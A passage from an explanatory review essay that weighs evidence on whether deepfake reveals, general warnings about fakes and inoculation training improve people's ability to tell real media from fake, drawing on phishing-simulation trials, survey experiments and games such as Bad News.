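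Most viewers seem to have suspected something, and they rated the deepfakes as far less believable than the genuine speeches. Their opinions of Pelosi and Buma still fell, especially among the politicians' own supporters, perhaps because opponents already thought poorly of them. The videos did not change people's political beliefs, so Americans who watched the fake Pelosi did not become more sympathetic to the riot.

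Some participants read a fact-check straight after the video, which made them even less likely to believe the footage but did not repair the politician's reputation. A media literacy warning before the video had almost no effect. The damage largely faded on its own by the end of the week. Americans who saw the deepfake twice thought even less of Pelosi, though they found it no more believable, so the harm might last longer when a clip keeps reappearing in people's feeds.

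The fact-checks in this study rebutted the false statements point by point rather than showing how someone made the video. A viewer who reads a rebuttal of an extreme speech is still thinking about the politician and the speech. Peele's reveal showed the impersonator on screen, which might do more to separate Obama from the words, but Vaccari and Chadwick did not measure opinions of Obama.

Fact-checks were more successful in another experiment, so the failure that Hameleers and colleagues found is not a general rule. In *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, Dan (2025) showed some of 2,085 participants fake evidence of politicians' scandals involving sex, corruption or prejudice. The fake videos substantially harmed the politicians' reputations, while text-only fakes did not, and journalists' fact-checks reduced the harm. A cautious demonstrator should still assume that a reveal may leave some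 of the damage, and should fake someone who has agreed to it, as Josh Lowenthal did for CivAI.

### What happens when employers fool their staff

None of these experiments followed people for more than a week or tested whether they fell for the next deception. Employers have run a similar test by email for years. Phishing uses deceptive messages to get people to open a harmful file or hand over a password. Many organisations send their staff harmless imitations, and anyone who falls for one sees a web page that reveals the test and explains the clues they missed. Security companies sell this as "embedded training", on the theory that people learn best immediately after a mistake.

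*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reports a 15-month study of 14,733 employees at a large Swiss company. Each employee received eight fake phishing emails at random times. The company had randomly chosen half of them to see a training page if they did something dangerous, such as entering a password on the linked site. The page explained the test and offered an optional video and optional quizzes. The other half saw no such page.

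The half with the training page did worse afterwards. They took 2,730 dangerous actions, equal to about 4.6 per cent of the emails they received, compared with 2,155, or about 3.7 per cent, in the other half. In the half with training, 801 people clicked on two or more of the eight emails, compared with 647 in the half without.

Lain and colleagues suspect that the training page gave people a false sense of security. They sent a questionnaire to 1,000 participants after the trial and received 151 complete responses. Of those who remembered the page, 43 per cent said seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40 per cent agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought the page had stopped a real attack. The respondents were a small, self-selected group, so this explanation is plausible but far from established.

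A later trial had a better result. For *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), Lain, Jost and colleagues sent three fake emails over about six weeks to 4,554 employees of a Swiss company. The table shows the results for employees who entered their details on at least one of the fake sites.

| What people received after a mistake | Number who fell for at least one email | Fell for two | Fell for all three |
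|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 127 | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Training page | 151 | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Email threatening compulsory training | 136 | 14.0% | 1.5% |

The training page appears to have helped, mostly by preventing a third mistake, but the numbers are tiny. About ten people in the group that received nothing fell for all three emails, compared with one in the training group. The threatening email contained no lesson about phishing and worked at least as well as the page, so Lain and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the reminder that phishing exists rather than from the teaching. That seems likely, although the email did more than remind employees, since it also went to their managers.

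In interviews with 25 of the participants, the researchers again heard from people who had misunderstood the reveal. Some thought the test was a real attack that the company's IT department had blocked. Others had become overconfident in their abilities or too sure that mistakes had no consequences.

The largest of these randomised trials took place at UC San Diego Health, an American hospital system. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed eight months of phishing tests on 19,789 employees. The hospital randomly divided them into a control group and four groups with different training pages, some of which were interactive or discussed the exact email that had fooled the employee. Members of the control group who clicked on a link saw only an error message, so they had no reason to think it had been a test.

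On average, employees in the training groups failed 1.7 percentage points less often than those in the control group. The difference was statistically significant, but the choice of email mattered far more. A message about resetting an Outlook password fooled 1.8 per cent of recipients, and one about a change to the holiday policy fooled 30.8 per cent. Over the eight months, 56 per cent of employees clicked at least once, including hundreds who avoided the first seven emails but fell for the eighth.

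Few people paid attention to the lesson. More than half of the visits to the training pages ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24 per cent of the sessions. Those who finished an interactive session were about 19 per cent less likely to fail later than those who started one and left. The finishers may have been more careful to begin with. But people who finished the non-interactive pages did no better than those who left, which makes that explanation less convincing.

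The results of the three trials would make sense if a reveal works mainly as a reminder that soon wears off. The trial with emails about two weeks apart found a benefit, the one with monthly emails found a small benefit, and the one with emails roughly every two months found none. But the trials differed in many other ways, and a fading reminder cannot explain why trained staff in the first Swiss study did worse than untrained staff.

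*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) also found signs of harm in records of 17 campaigns of fake emails sent to 19,341 staff at an American university. Employees who clicked on one fake email clicked on the next one 20 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for those who had not clicked. Most of that gap exists because some people are always more likely to click. After adjusting for this, Hydari and colleagues estimate that being fooled and then taught raised the chance of clicking next time by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. Everyone who clicked saw a teaching page, so the study cannot separate the effect of the page from that of clicking. The estimate also depends on statistical adjustment instead of random assignment.

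However, the increase largely disappeared when the page appealed to emotion or urged people to report suspicious emails. Pages that marked up the clues in the email made matters slightly worse. Deepfake demonstrations often end in a similar way, by pointing out the flaws in the fake. It might be more useful to tell people what to do next, such as calling the supposed speaker back on a known number.

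*Beyond the Click* (Dawkins and Haney, 2026) calls the value of phishing tests "a hotly-debated topic". *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, 2025) reports that, within six months, repeated tests and training halved the rate at which more than 1,300 employees at 20 organisations fell for fake emails. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion from a study of 12,511 people at an American financial technology firm. Falling failure rates are difficult to interpret unless untrained people receive the same emails at the same time, because some emails fool more people than others. At UC San Diego Health, sending the message about holidays first and the one about passwords last could have produced a large apparent improvement.

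The first Swiss study found one measure that clearly worked. Some of the fake emails carried a short notice that the message looked suspicious, and these notices cut dangerous actions by about two-thirds, from 2,994 to 998. A notice shows people which message to suspect, which a general lesson cannot do. But the company put the notices only on its own fake emails. In ordinary use, a filter would also flag some genuine messages, and people might ignore the notices or start to distrust honest senders.

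### How far the email results apply to deepfakes

The phishing trials counted only mistakes on fake emails, so even the 1.7-point improvement in San Diego could come from people becoming more suspicious of email in general. Staff at the Swiss company also reported 7,191 emails that were not part of the test, and about half of these were harmless. The company had software to check the reports, so the false alarms did little harm. A television viewer who decides that a genuine news report is fake has no such check.

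Demonstrations may work better than phishing tests for two reasons. People who attend a briefing or watch a documentary have set aside time for it, while employees who fall for a phishing test see the training page in the middle of a busy day and close it within seconds. The whole audience of a demonstration also sees the reveal, including the people who weren't fooled.

But deepfakes are probably harder to teach. A phishing email usually contains a clue that the reader can check, such as the sender's address or a link's destination, and the same kind of clue will still be useful next year. A good deepfake may contain no visible flaw. Most demonstrations also happen only once, so they are unlikely to protect anyone for long if the effect of a reminder fades within weeks.

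The false sense of security might carry over as well. Someone who has just watched a broadcaster expose its own fake could come to expect that someone will always expose fakes. That expectation would be wrong on social media, where most of the deepfakes Rijsbosch and colleagues found had no platform label. No study of deepfake reveals seems to have tested for this effect.

It is also hard to find a trial that fools people with a cloned voice or an AI-written scam, reveals the trick and then measures what they do weeks later. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) examines how people perceive synthetic voices in phone scams, not how they behave later. Ethics may be part of the reason. The phishing trials could measure the effect of the reveal because some employees went months without learning that they had fallen for a test. Researchers can hardly leave people believing a deepfake of a politician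 for that long, and Vaccari and Chadwick explained the deception to everyone at the end of the survey.

A trial could avoid this problem by comparing people who see a fake and its reveal with people who see neither. A month later, both groups would judge a mixture of real and fake recordings, with information about the source of each. Such a trial could not isolate the effect of the reveal, but it would show whether watching the whole demonstration is better than watching nothing, which the Obama experiment left open.

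## Telling people that convincing fakes exist

Most people hear about deepfakes before anyone fools them with one. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, report that a March 2021 search of popular American news sites returned 11,700 articles about deepfakes, 62.5 per cent of which contained words such as "threat" or "danger". Warnings like these cost much less than a staged fake and can reach far more people. But they do not help people identify which recordings are fake, so they may make people doubt real recordings as much as fake ones.

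### How a warning could change what people believe

The usual explanation comes from truth-default theory, which holds that people believe what others tell them unless something makes them suspicious. Timothy Levine, who studies deception at the University of Oklahoma, traces the theory to an experiment he and Steve McCornack published in 1990. Participants who were warned that the people they were judging might lie became more suspicious, but they still believed more often than they doubted. Levine at first put this down to lazy thinking, but later decided it was sensible, since most people are honest most of the time and nobody could check everything they hear.

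According to the theory, people usually accept a message without considering that it might be false. They consider it only when something triggers the thought, such as an obvious motive to lie or a tip-off from someone else. Levine's favourite example is the research assistant who poses as a fellow participant in an experiment. The real participants almost never suspect anything.

News that software can imitate a face also triggers suspicion. A viewer who would have accepted a video now wonders whether it is real, but has no new way to find out. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, writes that in studies of lying, suspicion usually makes people better at recognising lies and worse at recognising the truth, and the gains and losses cancel out. In terms of signal detection, the threshold for judging something a lie falls, while d′, the ability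 to tell lies from truth, stays the same. Where nearly everything is true, the losses outweigh the gains.

In *Lie–truth judgments*, Levine and Street compare Levine's theory that people believe by default with a rival, the adaptive lie detector account, in which people weigh whatever information they have by how useful it seems. If the rival is right, a warning probably works by raising people's estimate of how common fakes are, and adding that fakes are rare should limit the damage. If Levine is right, any mention of fakes might be enough to arouse suspicion.

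The theory also creates a difficulty for experiments, because asking people whether a video is real is itself a trigger. In a typical study, everyone has to answer that question, including those who received no warning. Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?*, tracked the eyes of 40 people to see how much the question matters. The participants first watched 20 five-second clips and described what happened in each, then watched 20 more and judged whether AI had made them. Half the clips in each set came from Veo 3.1, a video generator Google released in October 2025.

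One generated clip showed a balloon bursting while, nearby, a single stick turned into two. When participants were simply watching, they looked mostly at the balloon. When they were trying to detect AI, they spread their attention more widely and looked more at the stick. Their detection accuracy was only moderate, averaging 66.4 per cent. Everyone did the detection task second, so practice or tiredness may explain some of the change in how they watched. Still, survey questions probably put even unwarned people on guard, so comparing them with warned people would understate how a warning affects someone who is idly scrolling.

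### A warning above a political video

Ternovski and colleagues ran the best-known test of warning people about deepfakes in two online experiments in 2020. For the first, they filmed an actor playing a politician who wanted to make doctors try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine, then made a deepfake of the speech by swapping in another version of the face. They randomly assigned 1,396 Americans to watch the real video or the deepfake, with or without a warning above it. The warning said that computer scientists were "increasingly concerned" about deepfakes, and that a computer could now convincingly make people appear to say things they had never said.

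At the end of the survey, participants rated how far they agreed that the video was a deepfake, on a seven-point scale from −3 to 3. The warning raised the average rating by 0.5 points for the deepfake and 0.73 points for the real video. This difference could be due to chance (p = .19), but there was no sign of the larger effect on the deepfake that the makers of such warnings hope for.

People who saw the real video without a warning were more likely to drop out of the survey than everyone else (4.9 per cent against 1.8 per cent), which could have distorted the comparison. The researchers therefore calculated their margins of error using worst-case assumptions about the missing answers, and the effect of the warning remained.

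The second experiment used a real clip of Mitt Romney from a 2002 debate, when he was running for governor of Massachusetts. In it, he promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion, an unusual position for a Republican. All 1,925 participants knew his party. The warning raised their average rating of the clip as a deepfake by 0.26 points. The table shows how many people took each side, excluding the answers for the real video in the first experiment.

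| What people watched | Said it was not a deepfake | Neither | Said it was a deepfake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake of the actor, no warning | 43.7% | 32.1% | 24.2% |
| Deepfake of the actor, with warning | 25.7% | 38.9% | 35.4% |
| Real clip of Romney, no warning | 29.9% | 45.9% | 24.2% |
| Real clip of Romney, with warning | 24.8% | 40.6% | 34.6% |

The warning raised the share of people who called the deepfake fake by about 11 percentage points, and the share who called the real Romney clip fake by about 10. In signal-detection terms, each change is equivalent to lowering the threshold for calling a video fake by about a third of a standard deviation. The two results come from different people and different videos, so the comparison is rough, but they are what we would expect if the warning only made people more suspicious.

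The warning also kept some voters from learning Romney's position on abortion, even though they had just watched him state it. The share who said it was true that he had ever "supported women's access to abortion" fell by 14.1 percentage points. When the researchers instead asked people to name any three facts about him, the share who described him as pro-choice fell by only 3.1 points. The two figures are compatible because many people would not have thought to mention abortion.

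This kind of mistake also happens outside surveys. Ternovski and colleagues mention a 2021 case in which Pennsylvania police accused a woman of making a deepfake of high school cheerleaders vaping. Forensic experts found no evidence that anyone had manipulated the video. The arresting officer said he had relied on his "naked eye".

### How far the result applies

Part of the effect may come from where the warning appeared. Viewers were not told that the video was fake, but people usually assume that a notice is there for a reason, so they could sensibly take a warning about deepfakes directly above a video as a hint about that video. They would get no such hint from a documentary about deepfakes they had seen the previous week.

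The Romney clip was also especially easy to doubt. The researchers chose it because it contradicted what people expected of a Republican, and a viewer who has just learned about deepfakes can readily explain the contradiction by assuming the clip is fake. A warning might cast less doubt on a clip of a politician saying something predictable.

Ternovski and colleagues note further limits. They tested an alarmist message that offered no help in judging videos, and they caution that other kinds of information about deepfakes may not have the same effect. They measured the effect in the same survey that delivered the message, so it might have faded later. Their participants came from an online panel instead of a representative sample of voters, but this is probably the least serious problem, since studies using such panels have usually found effects similar to those in representative samples.

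Other researchers have also found that awareness does little to help people detect fakes, though the size of the effect may vary. *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes even with prior warnings*, a report by the psychology news site PsyPost, covers an experiment by Andrew Lewis and colleagues on 1,093 people in the United Kingdom. Even when warned that at least one video in a series was altered, participants had a limited ability to identify which. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) cites a 2021 study in which neither awareness nor the offer of money helped people detect deepfakes.

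### Watching AI make a fake

The experiment that Tulin and colleagues ran in Canada in November 2023 comes closest to testing an actual capability demonstration. Some participants watched a two-minute video in which ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney produced a fake news article and a realistic picture of Vladimir Putin being convicted of war crimes. Others watched the same tools produce a poem and a picture of a car made of potatoes. A control group watched nothing. Everyone then judged eight news items, half of them real.

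This design avoids the problem of the hint, because the demonstration came before all eight items and was not attached to any of them. Tulin and colleagues also left out the steps for getting around ChatGPT's safeguards, so viewers could not copy the method. Most people who saw the Putin video said it had scared them and that they did not know "what to believe anymore".

Their judgements changed much less than these comments suggest. Their odds of calling a news item fake were 1.16 times those of the control group (p = .019). If the control group called about 52 per cent of items fake, viewers of the Putin video would have called about 56 per cent fake. Over eight items, that is one extra "fake" verdict for every three or four viewers. The increase did not differ detectably between real and fake news, and viewers' ability to tell the two apart (d′) was almost the same with the demonstration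 (0.14) as without it (0.12).

Even this small increase in doubt is uncertain. The analysis that detected it appears to treat more than 7,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave eight, and this tends to overstate a result's certainty. When Tulin and colleagues instead calculated one threshold for each person, the average c was −0.07 in the control group and −0.22 after the Putin video. The group that saw the video was therefore more inclined to call things fake, but the differences among the three groups could be due to chance (p = .117).

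It is unclear whether the harmless demonstration also caused doubt. The odds of a "fake" verdict were 1.11 times as high after the art video as in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance (p = .183). But the art group did not differ detectably from the Putin group either (p = .657), and a minority of the art group still called the video "scary" or "very concerning". Demonstrators therefore can't assume that a cheerful example will avoid causing doubt. Perhaps a threatening example causes more doubt, or perhaps people who see an AI-generated picture of a potato car work out for themselves that AI could also generate one of a war crimes trial.

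People already familiar with generative AI were less likely than others to call news fake. This could mean that suspicion fades as the technology becomes ordinary, or that people who use AI trusted news more in the first place.

### Doubt that a direct question misses

A warning can weaken a recording's influence even when people don't say the recording is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed Americans a video in which a fictional local official, secretly filmed in a bar, admitted taking a bribe. Some participants saw an actor's real performance and others saw a deepfake of it. In one experiment, from April 2023, some participants first read a general warning that deepfakes exist.

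The general warning made no detectable difference to whether people thought the video was a deepfake, but it made them less sure that the official was guilty. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average rating of guilt fell from 2.14 to 0.73 among those who saw the deepfake, and from 2.18 to 1.49 among those who saw the real video. Ternovski and colleagues' participants did become more likely to say that a video was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky had only about 40 people in each group, so they could easily have missed an effect of that size.

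Clark and Lewandowsky recommend avoiding general warnings altogether, to prevent cynicism. This recommendation goes somewhat beyond their evidence. In their experiment, the warning reduced belief in the fake confession about twice as much as it reduced belief in the real one, as desired, although the difference could again be chance. A larger experiment that asked the same question about guilt would be more informative than another that only asked people whether a video is fake.

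### Doubt from other efforts against false information

Like warnings about AI, other measures against false information can make people more doubtful in general. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) tested common measures on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong in 2022. Each participant saw two imitation Facebook posts, then rated the accuracy of three true claims and two false ones on a four-point scale. The table shows how the American groups differed from a control group.

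| What Americans saw | Belief in false claims | Doubt about true claims |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checks stressing who made a claim | −0.35 | +0.11 |
| Fact-checks stressing the claim itself | −0.37 | No clear change |
| Tips for spotting false news | −0.14 | No clear change |
| Tips for spotting biased news | No clear change | +0.10 |
| News coverage of misinformation | −0.14 | +0.13 |
| The same coverage, saying that misinformation is not widespread | −0.27 | +0.13 |

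Of these, news coverage of misinformation is the closest to telling people that fakes exist. It lowered belief in false claims and in true claims by almost the same amount. If believing a false claim is as bad as disbelieving a true one, such coverage improves people's judgement only where about 47 per cent or more of claims are false. In Poland it reduced people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. In the United States only the fact-checks improved that ability, and they addressed particular claims rather than the general danger.

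The last row of the table bears on the disagreement between truth-default theory and its rival. Telling people that misinformation is not widespread did not reduce their doubt about true claims, which is easier to explain if merely mentioning misinformation triggers doubt. But the posts gave no figure for how common misinformation is, and a warning with a figure such as "about one in twenty" might work better than one with aiphrase such as "not many". More than a third of the participants also failed a question that checked whether they had taken in what they saw.

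Two of the results are more reassuring. Most of the posts did not affect people's trust in journalists, scientists, the government or other institutions, so doubt about particular claims had not become a general loss of trust. When Hoes and colleagues questioned the Americans again a week later, all the effects had disappeared, including the useful ones. One warning is therefore unlikely to make anyone permanently cynical. People who see such warnings every few days might stay suspicious, but none of these experiments tested repeated warnings. The posts also had no clear effect in Hong Kong, where the participants were younger and may already have been used to such messages.

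### Newer generators

Ternovski, Tulin, Hoes and their colleagues ran their experiments between 2020 and 2023, and both the technology and the audience have changed since then. Some of Ternovski and colleagues' participants may have first heard of deepfakes from the warning itself. Few people can be unaware of deepfakes now, so a warning today is more a reminder than news. It is also more credible, because people have seen what the tools can do.

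Nobody seems to have repeated the early experiments with current video generators. The closest study is *Seeing Is Not Believing* (Wolf, Samaradivakara et al., 2026), a small experiment with 100 participants. Some watched AI-generated videos that were clearly labelled as such, while a control group watched videos made by people. Both groups then watched videos made by people. Despite the labels, those who had started with AI videos were more doubtful that the later ones were authentic and less confident in their own judgement. Every later video was authentic, so the extra doubt was mistaken, and the study cannot show whether the same people would have been better at spotting a fake.

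Misplaced doubt can harm honest publishers. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news agency photograph or a similar AI image. Many who saw the real photograph thought it was AI-generated. Those who believed they had seen an AI image were about 10 percentage points less interested in the publisher's newsletter and rated its quality lower by a similar amount, even if the picture was real. The researchers randomly assigned the pictures but not the beliefs, so some of these readers may have suspected the photograph because they already disliked the publisher.

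### When more doubt is justified

One reply to this evidence is that people should be more suspicious than they were in 2020, because fakes are more common. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that AI-generated falsehoods now make up nearly a quarter of what the British fact-checking organisation examines. In CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (October 2026), Hany Farid, a leading expert on digital manipulation, estimates that half of the widely viewed content on the internet is fake.

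Full Fact's figure is weak evidence of what ordinary people see, because fact-checkers pick out material that already looks doubtful. Farid's estimate of half would matter a great deal if it were right, because in the worked example of 1,000 clips, a lower threshold began to reduce errors once about 42 per cent of the clips were fake. The American results for news coverage give a similar figure. But Farid's estimate is twice the share of misleading posts that Science Feedback found on TikTok, even in a sample of contested topics. "Fake" can also include AI-made entertainment that misleads nobody.

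Constant suspicion is tiring even where fakes are common, and Russell's *Who Bears the Costs of Fake AI Images and Misinformation Online?* (2026) describes research on the limits and drawbacks of leaving individuals to cope in this way. Levine advises people to be "selectively suspicious". He thinks trust works well where most people are honest and being fooled does little harm, and suspicion works well where deception is common or dangerous. A warning could apply this principle by naming places where fakes are common, such as anonymous accounts in the last days of an election campaign. None of these experiments tested such a warning, so nobody knows whether it would leave people's trust in an established broadcaster intact.

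## Teaching people to tell fakes from real material

Teaching is meant to show people what to be suspicious of, which a warning alone does not do. The best-known theory of how to do this dates from the early 1960s, when the American psychologist William McGuire studied beliefs that hardly anyone had heard challenged, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. A short essay against such a belief could weaken it badly, because people had never had to defend it. They resisted better if they had first read a weak version of the attack and a reply to it. McGuire compared this to a vaccine and called it inoculation. *Inoculation theory in the post-truth era* (Compton, van der Linden and colleagues, 2021) reviews how researchers have since applied the idea to contested science, misinformation and conspiracy theories.

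For inoculation to work, people have to feel a threat, meaning they realise that someone could change their mind. They then see an attack that is strong enough to make them think but too weak to persuade them, along with a refutation of it. A broadcaster that reveals its own presenter to be artificial gives viewers the threat and an example of an attack. Whether they also get a refutation depends on how much the programme explains.

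McGuire wanted to protect beliefs that people already held, and his method would have protected a false belief just as well. Someone judging recordings, by contrast, has to accept the real ones and reject the fakes, so greater resistance is not in itself a sign of success.

In much of the early work on misinformation, researchers inoculated people against a single claim. *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* describes experiments on the false claim that scientists disagree about whether humans are changing the climate. Inoculation largely preserved the effect of a message about the scientific consensus, among both Democrats and Republicans, and it still gave full protection when people saw the false claim a week later. An election office could inoculate voters against a specific deepfake, such as a cloned voice announcing the wrong polling day, if it knew the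 fake was coming. Usually nobody knows in advance, so researchers have turned to "broad-spectrum" inoculation against techniques that many false messages share.

In passive inoculation, people read or watch an explanation. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) used short videos about manipulation techniques. In active inoculation, people guess which items are false or make false material themselves. In *Bad News*, a free browser game that takes about 15 minutes, players act as fake news producers who must gain followers without losing credibility. They use six techniques, including impersonation, conspiracy theories and trolling. *Go Viral!* is a similar five-minute game about COVID-19. Visitors to CivAI's Deepfake Sandbox take a similar role as makers of fake material.

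### The dispute over inoculation games

People have played the game *Bad News* more than a million times, and the British Cabinet Office, the World Health Organization and the United Nations have supported a similar game, *Go Viral!*. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) tested whether such games make players better at telling true news from fake or only more suspicious.

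They reanalysed five published papers on the two games. They measured discrimination by AUC, where 0.5 is guessing, and bias by an index that runs from −1 (calling everything true) to +1 (calling everything false). The table shows the four experiments that had their own comparison group, whose members played Tetris or no game. Each cell gives the average before and after.

| Experiment | AUC, players | AUC, comparison group | Bias, players | Bias, comparison group |
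|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bad News*, 96 players | 0.73 → 0.75 | 0.70 → 0.71 | 0.07 → 0.24 | 0.03 → 0.07 |
| *Bad News*, 58 players | 0.88 → 0.88 | 0.87 → 0.86 | −0.16 → 0.14 | −0.21 → −0.14 |
| *Bad News*, 54 players | 0.74 → 0.77 | 0.71 → 0.71 | 0.05 → 0.20 | −0.01 → 0.03 |
| *Go Viral!*, 151 players | 0.86 → 0.89 | 0.84 → 0.86 | 0.05 → 0.21 | 0.08 → 0.11 |

Players' AUC, a measure of how well they told true news from false, rose by only 0.01 to 0.03 more than the comparison groups' did. Their bias towards calling news false rose by 0.11 to 0.23 more. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham conclude that the games mostly make people more inclined to reject news of any kind.

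Their largest sample, 13,564 people who played *Bad News* online, looks like an exception because AUC rose from 0.88 to 0.91. But the test had only three false items, which the researchers had invented, and two true ones about major world events. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham argue in *Re-Examining the Bad News Game* that many players would have known the true stories already. A general increase in suspicion would then lower the ratings of the invented stories but barely change those of the familiar ones, which would look like better discrimination.

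A study of 1,002 people in India found a bigger improvement. However, all participants judged the same set of headlines before the game and the same second set afterwards, and the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 150 Indian participants and gave about half of them the sets in reverse order. Average AUC was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it, and bias did not change significantly either.

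Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023), in *Mixed news about the Bad News Game*, describe four replications by separate teams of psychology students, who used more true posts than the original experiment had. In all four, the game reduced belief in true posts as much, or almost as much, as belief in false ones. The game's own researchers had seen a similar result. Maertens (2020) records that the average rating of real news among 58 players fell from 5.71 to 5.30 on a seven-point scale, but warns that the test had too few real items to be reliable.

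*A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reached a much more favourable conclusion from 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. It found that games and videos both helped people tell misinformation from reliable information, and neither made people more sceptical or more credulous overall.

Sample size explains part of the disagreement. Most of the experiments in the 2023 reanalysis were too small to detect a slight improvement, although all the differences in the table are in that direction. Pooling data from tens of thousands of people makes even a slight improvement detectable, but it may still matter little in practice. A rise of 0.01 in AUC means that a person ranks a true item above a false one in one more pair out of every hundred.

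The two analyses also cover different interventions, since Modirrousta-Galian and Higham looked only at games. Videos may work better, or their effect may be easier to show. For example, researchers might show people a video explaining the false dichotomy, then test them on posts with and without one. People can improve at that task without getting better at telling whether a story is true, because honest writers use false dichotomies too. Seabrooke and colleagues make a similar point about *Bad News*, which teaches players to associate polarising language with misinformation. They cite research that found highly polarised coverage in reputable newspapers.

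The psychologist Tom Stafford points out in *Helping people spot misinformation* that all 33 experiments in the favourable analysis came from one extended research group. If they share a flaw, such as false items that are unrealistically easy to recognise, more experiments like them add little to the evidence. Stafford still became more inclined to think inoculation works. The critics are also a small group, since Modirrousta-Galian and Higham also co-wrote the Indian replication, but the students' replications give the critics some independent support.

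The games therefore seem likely to make players slightly better at telling fake items from real ones, at least for the kinds of item these researchers use. They may well also reduce trust in true news, because bias rose more among players in all four experiments in the table and the student teams saw belief in true posts fall.

Inoculation games may work better if they tell players whether their answers are right. Seabrooke and colleagues summarise another team's experiments with such feedback. In one, with 882 participants, the ability to tell real news from fake rose by 0.19 standard deviations, and people became slightly more willing to believe news. Seabrooke and colleagues consider gains of this size negligible, but at least players did not become more sceptical of news, which is the usual result.

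### Training people on deepfakes

Some deepfake studies include no real recordings, so they cannot show whether trust became better calibrated. In *Immunizing the Public Against AI-Generated Disinformation*, Zhang, Kim and Scott (2025) gave some people a text or game meant to inoculate them against deepfakes, gave others neither, and then showed them all a fake video of Joe Biden or Donald Trump. Inoculation made people more aware of deepfakes and made the fake seem less credible. It also strengthened their intention to debunk deepfakes and look for more information, though people do not always act on their intentions. Participants who saw a fake that contradicted their own views also agreed more with its message, so the videos may have persuaded some people despite the inoculation.

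*Psychological inoculation against deepfakes*, a preregistered experiment with 297 people, comes closer to a real test. Participants watched either an unrelated video or an inoculation video, which warned that deepfakes might manipulate them, then showed weakened examples and debunked them. Everyone then classified ten videos as real or fake. The inoculated group's accuracy was 0.625 standard deviations higher, which would be a substantial effect. But the confidence interval printed beside that figure runs from 0.61 to 1.32, so one of the numbers may be wrong.

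The result is also a single accuracy score that combines real and fake videos, so it does not show how many real videos each group rejected.

*Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* reports results for real and fake images separately. The researchers recruited 1,200 Americans and analysed the answers of 1,112. Five groups received different lessons, and a control group received none. Everyone then judged five real images and ten AI-made ones.

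| Lesson | Fakes recognised | Real images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 84.0% |
| Written tips about common flaws | 68.8% | 83.0% |
| The same tips with example images | 74.3% | 80.0% |
| A game of finding the flaws | 65.7% | 81.4% |
| Ten practice images with feedback | 60.0% | 84.3% |
| An explanation of how image generators work | 64.5% | 84.0% |

Only the two sets of tips significantly improved people's recognition of fakes. The explanation of how AI generates images did not, which is discouraging for demonstrations that show how the technology works but leave viewers to work out how to spot fakes. Feedback alone did not significantly help either, but ten images may be too few to learn from.

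The paper's test did not settle whether the lessons made people more sceptical of real images, although the paper concludes that none of them did. The researchers had decided to treat a change of up to five percentage points as negligible, but the result for the illustrated tips was compatible with anything from an improvement of about one point to a loss of about nine.

If the four-point loss in accuracy on real images shown in the table is genuine, the illustrated tips reduce total errors only where more than about 23 per cent of images are fake. Where 5 per cent are fake, they would increase errors from about 172 to 203 per 1,000 images. People given the plain written tips catch fewer fakes, but their accuracy on real images falls by only one point, so these tips would reduce total errors where more than about 12 per cent of images are fake.

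Kamali and colleagues gave 32 American intelligence analysts 30 minutes of training led by an expert. Half of the analysts judged one set of images before the training and a second set afterwards, and the other half saw the sets in reverse order. Kamali and colleagues report that training raised accuracy by 9 percentage points overall and by 14 points on real images, with no clear gain on AI-made ones.

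Those figures probably do not measure the effect of the training. They come from a regression term that compares how much the two halves improved. Both halves received the training, so the half that moved on to the easier images would improve more whether or not the training worked. A better measure compares analysts who judged an image before the training with those who judged the same image after it. Calculated from the regression's coefficients, the gains are then about 3 points on real images and 8 points on AI-made ones.

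The signal detection results, which average over both halves, fit this second reading. Discrimination (d′) rose by 0.36, and the threshold for calling an image AI-made fell slightly, by an amount that could be chance. So the training seems to have worked, but the improvement probably did not come mainly from real images, although the published accuracy figures suggest it did.

Even so, the analysts became no less accurate overall on real images, unlike people who took some earlier courses. Kamali and colleagues describe one course on computer-generated faces that raised accuracy on fakes by nearly 20 points but lowered it on real faces by 5. Their own trainer showed analysts seven real photographs with ordinary defects, such as poor focus and compression marks, to teach them that a defect doesn't prove an image is AI-generated. This may have helped, although the researchers did not test it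 separately.

### General and specific lessons

A long list of possible flaws can make people see flaws everywhere. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* with 524 people and face images from five generators. Three of the generators, StyleGAN2, StyleGAN3 and GRAM-HD, use an older method, the generative adversarial network. The other two are Stable Diffusion 3.5 and the image generator in OpenAI's GPT-5.

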